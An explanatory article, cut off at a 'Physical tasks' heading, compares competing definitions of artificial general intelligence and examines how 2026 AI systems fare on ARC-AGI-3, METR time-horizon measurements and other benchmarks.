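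One alternative is to combine the scores so that a single very low one pulls the total down. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) does this with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. Within general knowledge, GPT-4 got full marks in four subjects and zero in the fifth, culture. Its ordinary average is 80 out of 100, but the paper reports a geometric mean of 6.3. A true geometric mean would be zero, so the calculation must replace the zero with a tiny positive number, apparently about 0.0001. Replacing it with 1 instead would give about 40. The replacement matters even more for the overall score across the ten abilities. Both models have a zero for memory storage, so without a replacement both would score zero overall, and the 
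measure would show no progress between them.

Some of the scoring is also all or nothing. A model gets the four points for avoiding hallucinations (confident false statements) only if it hallucinates on less than 5% of a set of factual questions. Reducing the rate from 40% to 6% would earn no points.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits this definition with stating clearly who the comparison person is, but finds that it leaves unclear whether a system must also act without being prompted. Employers expect an adult to notice problems that nobody has pointed out, but a model could do well on a planning test without ever doing that.

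Publishing a definition doesn't mean that people will use it. When Huang claimed that AGI had arrived, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who co-wrote this definition, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* criticizes Marcus for then using a different set of ten requirements, which he had written for a bet, and says that several of them are closer to superintelligence than to AGI.

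### Levels of performance and generality

A single threshold for AGI gives no credit for being close to it. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, replace it with a grid. Performance, on one axis, is how well a system does compared with people. Generality, on the other, is the range of tasks on which it does that well. Legg is one of the co-authors, and here the standard is human ability instead of his and Hutter's formula. The examples in the table are the grid's own and date from 2023:

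| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow system | General system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator | People doing tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None yet |
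| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None yet |

At levels 2 to 4, the comparison group is adults who have the relevant skill. This choice of group can greatly change a result. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 adults can read music, and a system reads it better than 25 of them. The system is at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, which is "Competent". But it also beats the 950 adults who can't read music, so it does better than 97.5% of all 1,000 adults.

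The tasks are non-physical ones that people value, paid or unpaid. A system has to reach a given level on "most" of them, but Morris and colleagues don't specify how many that is. Suppose a system is at the 95th percentile on four tasks out of ten, the 60th on three and the 20th on three, so it meets the "Competent" standard on 70% of them. It is a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but not if "most" means 90%. Morris and colleagues expect the right figure to be very high, though probably below 100%, since individual people also have weaknesses.

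They want a benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks, and they don't provide a list themselves because they think no list could cover everything a general intelligence might do. They consider the ability to learn new skills essential to generality, because developers can't prepare a system for every use in advance. However, they don't decide whether a system must pass the learning tasks in particular. If a system only had to pass most of the tasks, it might qualify without learning anything.

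The grid measures performance in more detail than generality, which it classes only as narrow or general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to treating generality as a choice between two categories. Their paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), proposes five levels, based on how broad a range of tasks an agent has mastered. A program that can only translate, write software and play chess is hard to place in the grid but would be easier to place on a scale like this.

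Google DeepMind, where most of the grid's co-authors worked, followed it in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which makes several of the missing choices. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including learning, attention, reasoning and social cognition. A representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school does the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions and tools. The result is a profile showing what percentage of people the system beats in each faculty, so a failure to learn is visible even if the system scores well in other faculties.

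Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of their total, but *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* leaves it out of its ten faculties because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections. The paper's profiles are all hypothetical. Real ones would require better tests, which are especially scarce for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (awareness and control of one's own thinking).

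### Paid work as the standard

Other definitions use people's jobs as the tasks. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford University, proposed an employment test. AI programs would pass if they could do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and progress would be measured by the fraction of these jobs they could do acceptably. The standard is therefore an adequate worker, who need not be among the best in the field. Nilsson hoped that developers would build systems that could be taught new jobs, rather than a separate program for each job, but the test counts the jobs that machines can do in either case.

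OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Nilsson's test, because the systems have to work largely on their own and do better than people. But it doesn't specify which people they have to outperform. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) points out that definitions of this kind could refer to the best person at each task, an average person or someone chosen at random. Morris and colleagues think the Charter's definition best fits level 4 of their grid, which would mean outperforming 99% of skilled adults. The definition also doesn't mention learning, though many jobs require it.

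The phrase "most economically valuable work" also doesn't specify how to count work. Suppose an economy has 10 million cleaners who earn $30,000 a year and 2 million lawyers who earn $200,000. An AI system that could do only the lawyers' work would cover one of the two occupations, 17% of the workers and 57% of the wages. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, counts by money in his "Economic Turing Test", which Fletcher and Khan describe. An AI agent passes the test for a particular job if an employer decides to hire it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would say that "transformative AI", a term he prefers to AGI, exists once agents can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

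Economic definitions have the advantage of covering work that people care enough about to pay for. But Morris and colleagues note that some abilities, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no clear market price. They also object to any definition that requires companies to put a system to work, since laws or public opposition could prevent that even if the system could do the job. So they would count what a system could do, whether or not anyone uses it.

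An even simpler economic standard is profit. Leaked documents reportedly showed that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to treat $100 billion in profits as a condition for declaring AGI. This standard doesn't require comparing the system with a person, testing it on a list of tasks or showing that it can learn. Hendrycks and colleagues reject it because narrow products such as the iPhone can also be worth billions. According to Fletcher and Khan, the agreement excluded Microsoft from the benefits of any AGI that OpenAI developed. They warn that such a threshold can give companies a reason to delay declaring AGI or keep its definition vague, even if the technology hasn't changed.

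## Why do the definitions disagree?

Anyone who defines general intelligence has to decide which tasks count, how much weight each task gets, which people to use as the standard, how much time and computing power to allow, and whether to measure present skill or speed of learning. The definitions conflict because people have made these choices differently.

The organisers of a decathlon face the same choices when they look for the best all-round athlete. They include the pole vault but not swimming. Their scoring tables turn seconds and metres into points, and different tables could produce a different winner. The best all-rounder at a local club may finish last at the Olympics. The competition takes two days, which favours people who recover quickly. It also measures only what athletes can do on those two days, so a gifted teenager who has never held a javelin would do badly.

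### The choices in definitions of AGI

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, February 2026) sorts definitions along two axes. The capability axis separates definitions based on skill from those based on adaptive learning. The scope axis has four positions: anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, and anything important that people can do. Goldfeder and his co-authors leave out a possible third axis, whether the system has subjective experience, because no test could settle it.

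Their axes cover the choice of tasks and the choice between skill and learning, but not the human standard a system must meet. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has set that standard at different levels. In 2024 he described AGI as a system that could do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". In January 2026 he set a much higher standard, according to a transcript in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026). He said the system would need every human cognitive ability, including the ability to invent a theory as Einstein did or a new genre of art as Picasso did, and the physical skills of elite athletes.

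*被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) reports that Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein test". Testers would give an AI system only the scientific knowledge from before 1901 and see whether it arrived, without hints, at the results Einstein published in 1905. An AI with the abilities of an average physicist would fail this test.

The time limit matters just as much. Few English speakers could translate a page of Finnish in five minutes, but many could do it in a month with a dictionary and a grammar book. For AI systems, *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) lists separate limits on computation, memory, time, number of attempts and use of outside tools.

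One person can also apply two standards to the same system. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's work on Gemini, said he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago. But he thinks they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

### No Free Lunch

Counting every possible task equally would avoid the need to choose tasks, but every method would then tie on average. David Wolpert and William Macready proved this result, called the No Free Lunch theorem, for search methods in 1997.

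A small example shows why. Three boxes stand in a row, each either empty or holding a coin. Ann and Ben play separately, and each may open two boxes. Both open box 1 first. Ann bets that neighbouring boxes are alike, so she opens box 2 if box 1 held a coin and box 3 if it was empty. Ben opens box 3 after a coin and box 2 after an empty box. In the table, 1 stands for a coin and 0 for an empty box.

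| Boxes 1, 2 and 3 | Coins Ann finds | Coins Ben finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 1 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **8** | **8** |

They tie because knowing what is in box 1 doesn't help predict what is in the others. Whether or not box 1 holds a coin, box 2 holds one in half of the remaining arrangements, and so does box 3. A cleverer rule wouldn't help, even with a million boxes, as long as every arrangement counts equally and nobody opens the same box twice. Majumdar states a similar result for learning from examples, which is that every learning algorithm has the same expected error when averaged over all possible patterns.

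Now suppose coins come in clumps, so that the middle box never differs from both of its neighbours. This rules out two arrangements, 0 1 0 and 1 0 1. Over the other six, Ann finds 7 coins and Ben finds 5. Ben tied with Ann before only because he did better in the two arrangements that no longer occur.

The real world has many regularities like this. Nearly all possible arrangements of a million black and white dots look like the static on an old television, and a program that recognises faces doesn't need to work on static. Some regularities extend across many tasks. Neighbouring points in a photograph tend to have similar colours, and neighbouring towns tend to have similar weather, so a method that assumes nearby things are similar can do well at predicting both. The theorem therefore neither rules out nor guarantees a method that beats its rivals at most tasks people care about.

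Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue that no system could meet a definition that covers everything computable. They also argue that a system with finite energy can't divide it among infinitely many tasks, because the share for each task would shrink to nothing. This assumes that every task needs its own share, but a child who learns to add on paper can do any number of different sums with one method. Legg and Hutter's measure, which is among the definitions they reject, gives simple environments more weight, so the tie between Ann and Ben doesn't carry over to it.

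Goldfeder and colleagues have a stronger argument from practice. Training a model on several tasks can help when the tasks have something in common, but it can also make the model worse at some of them (negative transfer). AlphaFold made large gains in predicting protein structures because its developers designed it for that one problem. Goldfeder and colleagues expect a system that folds both proteins and laundry to be worse at proteins than a specialist, unless it has specialised parts inside it. But a system with such parts that did both jobs well would still have broad abilities, and a definition based on performance would count them.

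### Are people general?

LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast in late 2025 that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". He thinks people only seem general to themselves. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he gave chess as an example, saying people are terrible at it because they can't remember enough possible lines of play.

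In *Yann LeCun*, a clip from an AI Podcast interview, LeCun gives a more mathematical version of his argument. He treats the optic nerve as a million fibres that each carry one bit. Two fibres could carry 4 different signals, which allows 16 possible rules for answering yes or no to each signal. Five fibres could carry 32 signals, which allows over four billion rules. A million fibres allow 2^(2^1,000,000) rules, and the visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of them.

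The count does show that "general" can't mean "able to compute every possible rule". But almost all of these rules are arbitrary lists of answers, far too long for any physical object to store, so no machine could be general by this standard either.

LeCun also imagines a device that scrambles everything a person sees, always in the same way. The device loses no information, but he is certain that the visual cortex could never learn to cope with it. The cortex connects neurons that handle neighbouring points in an image, and the device would send those points to neurons that are far apart and unconnected.

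Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, as the No Free Lunch theorem implies. But he argued that a brain, like a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory), could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He thinks this is also true of foundation models, the large models on which developers build products such as chatbots. As for chess, he found it amazing that people had invented the game at all, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

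Goldfeder and colleagues answer that it is far from obvious that brains are approximate Turing machines. Even if they are, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The paper says people feel that their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human chess player ever, seems good at chess only because we compare him with other people, and it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that beats him.

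Hassabis and LeCun disagree more about how much time and memory to allow a learner than about the facts. Someone with a printout of many scrambled images, unlimited paper and several lifetimes could work out which points usually had similar colours, infer that those points were neighbours, and put the pictures back together. By Hassabis's standard, that person can learn to read the images, but LeCun argues that nobody could learn to see that way.

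A definition of AGI can't allow unlimited time and memory, because nearly any computer would then have the capacity Hassabis describes. An office computer that runs only payroll software could carry out any computation given the right program and enough storage, but it isn't generally intelligent. LeCun and his co-authors are right to insist on limits, but they go too far when they conclude that human intelligence is not general "in any meaningful way". The same person can learn to drive, draft contracts and play the violin in an ordinary lifetime, and "general" is a reasonable word for that range.

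### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose three criteria for a useful definition. It must be feasible, meaning that some system could meet it in theory. It must be internally consistent, so a definition that claims to be about generality must cover something truly general. It must also be assessable, meaning that there is a clear way to measure progress.

They find that seven well-known definitions each fail at least one criterion. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues' definition fails on consistency because it uses a well-educated adult as the standard, and adults aren't general. OpenAI's definition appears twice in their list. The entry credited to Morris and colleagues fails on consistency, and the entry credited to OpenAI can't be assessed. They note that a definition may fail for several reasons, so both verdicts could be correct. But the objection about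 consistency is mostly an objection to the word "general", and calling the goal "human-level AI" would answer much of it. They reply that the word matters because it leads researchers to imitate people instead of aiming for abilities that people lack.

Their alternative is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly the system learns new tasks. The definition doesn't require any particular design, though they favour systems that learn from unlabelled data and build an internal model of how the world works.

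SAI has problems with all three criteria:

- **Feasibility.** Some tasks leave no room for improvement. A careful adult never loses at noughts and crosses, so no system can exceed that adult's results. Taken literally, nothing could meet the definition. It would have to say "match or exceed".
- **Consistency.** The paper's abstract limits the human tasks to important ones, while its formal definition covers all of them. These are two different positions on the paper's own scope axis. The definition also compares systems with people, although the paper argues against tying benchmarks to human performance.
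- **Assessability.** Goldfeder and colleagues don't define which tasks are useful, and leave that question to others. They criticise definitions based on performance for requiring an ever-growing set of benchmarks, but speed of learning also has to be measured on some set of tasks. They don't say how fast is fast enough, so a system that took a thousand years to learn each task could meet the definition while doing terribly on the measure.

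Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, suggests a definition based on something easier to count. The fewer settings people must choose by hand, such as how large a step the training algorithm takes, the more adaptive the system is. He says no system has reached zero yet. But the definition also requires a system to perform competitively across "a diverse distribution of tasks", so testers still have to choose the tasks.

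### Generality relative to a distribution of tasks

Majumdar turns this dependence on tasks into a formal claim. Instead of asking whether agent *A* is an AGI, he asks whether the following statement is true:

AGI(*A* | *T*, *μ*, *Π*, *B*).

*T* is the set of tasks. The distribution *μ* gives the probability of drawing each task, so it acts as the weights. *Π* measures performance, and *B* is the budget of time, computation and other resources. For the statement to be true, the agent must meet nine conditions. It has to succeed on a large enough share of tasks, adapt within a task, benefit from earlier tasks, combine skills and cope with small changes to tasks. It also has to pursue goals, use tools well, judge its own chances of success accurately and obey constraints.

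According to Majumdar's theorem, the same agent can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof picks one task that the agent does well and one that it does badly. For example, an agent that is excellent at bookkeeping but very bad at cooking can pass if *μ* contains only bookkeeping, and fails if *μ* contains only cooking. The proof covers only how well the agent performs, and doesn't check every condition. One condition is that the agent benefits from earlier tasks, and a good score alone doesn't show that it has improved.

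The argument assumes that one number can express performance on a task, that the agent does better at some tasks than others, and that the verdict depends on averages or probabilities over randomly drawn tasks. It also allows any distribution, including one that contains a single task. Since the definition includes *μ*, the verdict should be expected to depend on it. The theorem doesn't show that reasonable distributions would give different verdicts. If testers considered only mixtures of tasks that resemble ordinary human life, an agent might pass under every such mixture.

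Majumdar also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes to the distribution can stop an agent from counting as an AGI, but his own theorem requires a larger change. Suppose the agent may fail on up to 5% of tasks and currently fails on none. If we replaced 3% of the tasks with ones it can't do, it would still pass the test of breadth. If it already failed on 4%, replacing slightly more than 1% of the tasks could make it fail the test.

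Majumdar finally proves that no program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether it is an AGI. He infers that a system can't rely on certifying its own general intelligence, or its successor's, as a step in improving itself. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which concerns what programs do when they may run for any length of time. If there are finitely many tasks and each has a time limit, a tester could in principle run the agent on all of them. Majumdar accepts that an agent could still improve its performance on tasks it can observe, so the result doesn't rule out self-improvement guided by tests.

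### Three candidates

Three hypothetical candidates show how much the choices matter:

- **The office model** has fixed weights. It works on its own and outperforms typical workers at most office tasks, which in this example account for most of the value of paid work. It never learns anything new.
- **The game learner** starts out knowing almost nothing, but masters an unfamiliar game in a few tries. Nobody has tested it on anything else.
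- **The average adult** has ordinary knowledge, a job and the usual human ability to learn. The question here is whether an AI with the same abilities would qualify.

| Definition | Office model | Game learner | Average adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: reward across all environments | Low score | Probably a high score | Probably a high score |
| Chollet: efficiency at gaining skills | About zero | High for games, unknown otherwise | High for human tasks |
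| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100 points on ten abilities | No | No | No |
| Morris and colleagues: "Competent AGI" | Yes, if "most" tasks means over half and learning is optional | No | No |
| OpenAI's Charter: outperforms humans at most valuable work | Yes, if typical workers are the standard | No | No |
| Hassabis, January 2026: every human ability at its highest level | No | No | No |
| Hassabis's reply to LeCun: can learn anything computable in principle | No, though its architecture might | Possibly | Yes |
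| Goldfeder and colleagues: SAI | No | No | No |
| Majumdar: nine conditions under a stated distribution | No | Possibly, if the tasks are games | Possibly, for everyday tasks |

Legg and Hutter's definition and Chollet's are scales without a pass mark, so their rows can only compare the candidates. The office model scores about zero on Chollet's scale because it never gains a skill it didn't start with. It fails Majumdar's conditions under any distribution because earlier tasks can't improve its performance on later ones.

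The average adult fails five of the nine definitions. Most adults would fall short of Morris and colleagues' "Competent" level at many tasks and lose points on Hendrycks and colleagues' list. A system that met those definitions would combine skills that are normally spread across many people. The average adult does well only under definitions that give credit for learning, or when the distribution of tasks suits an ordinary person.

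Some of these verdicts could change within a year. The game learner could qualify under the definitions based on performance after some practice if it proved able to learn office work as quickly as it learns games. The office model could stop qualifying under the same definitions if new laws and software changed most of its tasks, because its developers would have to retrain it, while the average adult could learn the new rules at work.

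## How general are the AI systems of 2026?

Real AI systems are somewhere between the office model and the game learner. They start with a lot of knowledge and can also work out some things that are new to them. The ARC-AGI series is the best-known attempt to test the ability to work out new things separately from prior knowledge.

### From coloured grids to games

Chollet released ARC-AGI-1 in 2019, along with his definition of intelligence as efficiency at gaining skills. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule, such as filling in every closed shape, turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each task has a different rule, so memorised answers don't help, and the official scores come from tasks the organisers keep private. People take about 30 seconds per task on average.

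The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of a public competition in 2020 solved about 20% of the private tasks with a program that tried out combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger didn't help much. Scores rose when companies built models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3. By Chollet's figures in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025), o3 cost about $30 per task in an efficient mode and about $3,000 in a less efficient one.

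ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning, and people took about five minutes per task. The foundation now believes that training has undermined both versions. A developer can ask a model to invent and solve similar tasks, then train it on the reasoning behind the solutions that a program confirms. If the developer repeats this until it covers millions of tasks, almost any private task will resemble something the model has practised. As evidence, the foundation cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's numerical code for colours, where 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This suggests that ARC tasks were common in the training data, but not that Google put them there to raise its score.

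Other critics thought the grids covered too little. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that every task has a single correct answer, which the test-taker finds by looking for the simplest rule. Few problems outside the test have that structure.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. The foundation made the private games different from the public ones so that practice on the public games would help less.

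### One game and its score

The game tu93 is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but nobody tells the player that. As in every ARC-AGI-3 game, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has at most seven controls: five keys, an undo key and a click on a cell. The easy first level serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played tu93 when it could also write and run code. Astra first wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then added one with rules for combat and another that modelled the patrols. It used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen.

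The score depends on how many actions the player needs, and thinking doesn't count as an action. Ten members of the public try each game. The human baseline for a level, *h*, is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it. An AI system that needs *a* actions gets a score for the level of

(*h* / *a*)².

If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that needs 10 scores 100%, one that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 50 scores 4%. The testers stop the run at five times the baseline, so a slower system scores 0%. A system that beats the baseline earns a small bonus.

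Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1/15 for the first to 5/15 for the last. Suppose a system matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47%. The overall score is the average of the game scores.

The foundation writes that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. A typical person would not necessarily complete them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

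The best AI model when the test came out in March, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of this rise came from training on similar games.

### What the surrounding software adds

A harness is the software around a model. It determines which tools the model can use, what information is kept between requests and how much of the earlier conversation each request includes. Memory is especially important in ARC-AGI-3 because the model gets a new request for every move.

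ARC Prize's Standard harness keeps any notes a model writes but discards the private reasoning behind each move. The model is like someone playing chess by post who forgets their plans after every move and, even with notes, has to analyse the position again each time. OpenAI found in July that the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which leaves room for at most 42 of the 64-by-64 grids. Astra's notes were unusually good. In a game with coloured parts that change length, it invented a shorthand for the length of each part, the next few changes to make and where to click to make them.

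The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. When a conversation gets too long, it summarises the earlier part (compaction). ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
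| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra does well at every effort setting with the Provider Adapter, so it can figure out the games when it has access to its earlier work. Retained reasoning may not fully explain the higher scores. There should be little private reasoning to retain when effort is set to "none", but Astra still scores 61.5 points higher than with the Standard harness. Compaction probably contributes too, but these results don't separate the effects of the two features.

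The 62.7% is the better figure for comparing models, because every company's model gets the same minimal software. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

The higher score is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, since the human testers could remember what they had been thinking. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But the baseline excludes people who failed a level, and the comparison doesn't account for cost. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

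The 99.9% is the score of the model and its memory features together. OpenAI offers these features to any developer, and they contain no advice about the games. Other harnesses include their designers' ideas about how to play. With a harness that Duke University researchers built around a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. TNW reports that Nvidia later built a harness with which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level. The model deserves less credit for that result if Nvidia's engineers tailored the harness closely to the games.

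### Claims that AGI has arrived

Brockman ended the launch of Astra on 3 September by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", and within days Huang claimed that AGI had arrived. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) interprets Brockman's remark as a prediction about how people will look back on this period, not as a report that Astra had passed a test. Bauschard himself calls Astra "proto-AGI", because the evidence doesn't yet show that it is capable of open-ended invention or outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

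The AGI Society assessed Astra against tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to converse like a person. It found that no test of AGI is generally accepted and that several had never been tried on Astra. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which asks whether a machine can create something its designers can't account for, the assessment relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. Astra's results on newer benchmarks were reported by OpenAI itself. They include 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which contains very difficult mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Unless people take the same tests, these percentages can't show whether Astra outperforms them at most valuable work, which is the standard for AGI in OpenAI's Charter.

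The AGI Society also warns against adding together the abilities of different systems. Around the same time, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the solution, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

The ARC Prize Foundation declined to call Astra AGI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, as saying the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". But the foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and ARC-AGI-3 covers only one family of games. Mike Knoop, a co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

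Some researchers think AI systems passed the threshold before Astra. Chen and colleagues argued earlier in 2026 that human-level intelligence already exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford made a related case in 2023. As Musser explains, Agüera y Arcas separates generality from ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general though barely articulate. He argues that predicting text requires so much knowledge of the world that a model trained to do it can attempt an open-ended range of other tasks.

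This is close to the "Emerging" level in Morris and colleagues' grid. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, disagrees because he thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people from less reading. A model could meet Agüera y Arcas's standard and still fail Bach's, so the two could disagree even if they agreed on what models can do.

### Longer tasks and reliability

A system that can do a task once may not do it reliably. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with time horizons. It records how long skilled people take on each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts, though the model itself may need only minutes.

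Suppose a model completes 95% of the tasks that take a person ten minutes, 80% of those that take an hour and 50% of those that take five hours. Its 50% horizon is five hours, but its 80% horizon is one hour. Even 80% is too low for many purposes. If a job consists of ten one-hour tasks that must all succeed, and failures are independent, the model will complete the job about 11% of the time.

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the original chart showed the 50% horizon of the best models doubling every four months. The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people need to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.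 But a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Equal steps on the chart aren't equally difficult, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For these systems, tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes, but above 30 minutes the difficulty rises steadily. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

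The chart may also be a poor guide to ordinary work, where nobody has prepared the task or written a program to grade it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with OpenAI's data on tasks inside the company. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models could handle with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. This evidence covers only a few months at one company, but it concerns the kind of work that economic definitions of AGI refer to.

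### Strengths and weaknesses

METR published its newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the tasks require judgement, and Newsroom America reports that models still do better at coding than at these. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

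The ARC Prize Foundation argued in April that reasoning models do well when their training covers the subject and their answers can be checked exactly. Exact checks are usually possible in mathematics and programming, but not for questions such as which research project to start. This explanation fits METR's results. Games also give a clear signal when the player completes a level, so Astra's performance on unfamiliar games in September may not contradict it.

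Performance on unfamiliar problems has been uneven as well. GPT-5.6 Sol, using the Standard harness, scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games but 7.8% on the official private ones. The private games are less familiar, but they are also harder for people, so the difference doesn't show how much unfamiliarity alone matters.

A newer model can be worse than its predecessor at particular tasks. TNW reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, found that Astra gave fewer false answers than its predecessor on a knowledge test but did worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning about long texts. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi had the impression that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more intelligent but in many ways less useful.

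Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "Jagged AGI" in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. His standard is an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. He asked the model for an original research paper, and it found a question about company registration fees, collected public data and wrote the analysis. Mollick thought the result was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because the model added a new analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. It also didn't preregister the study (publicly record the plan in advance), although he had asked it to. When he asked for a website about a poetry course, the first version was accurate but dull, and the model didn't notice. These are examples that one user chose, but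 they show a weakness that a test with fixed answers would probably miss.

### Physical tasks

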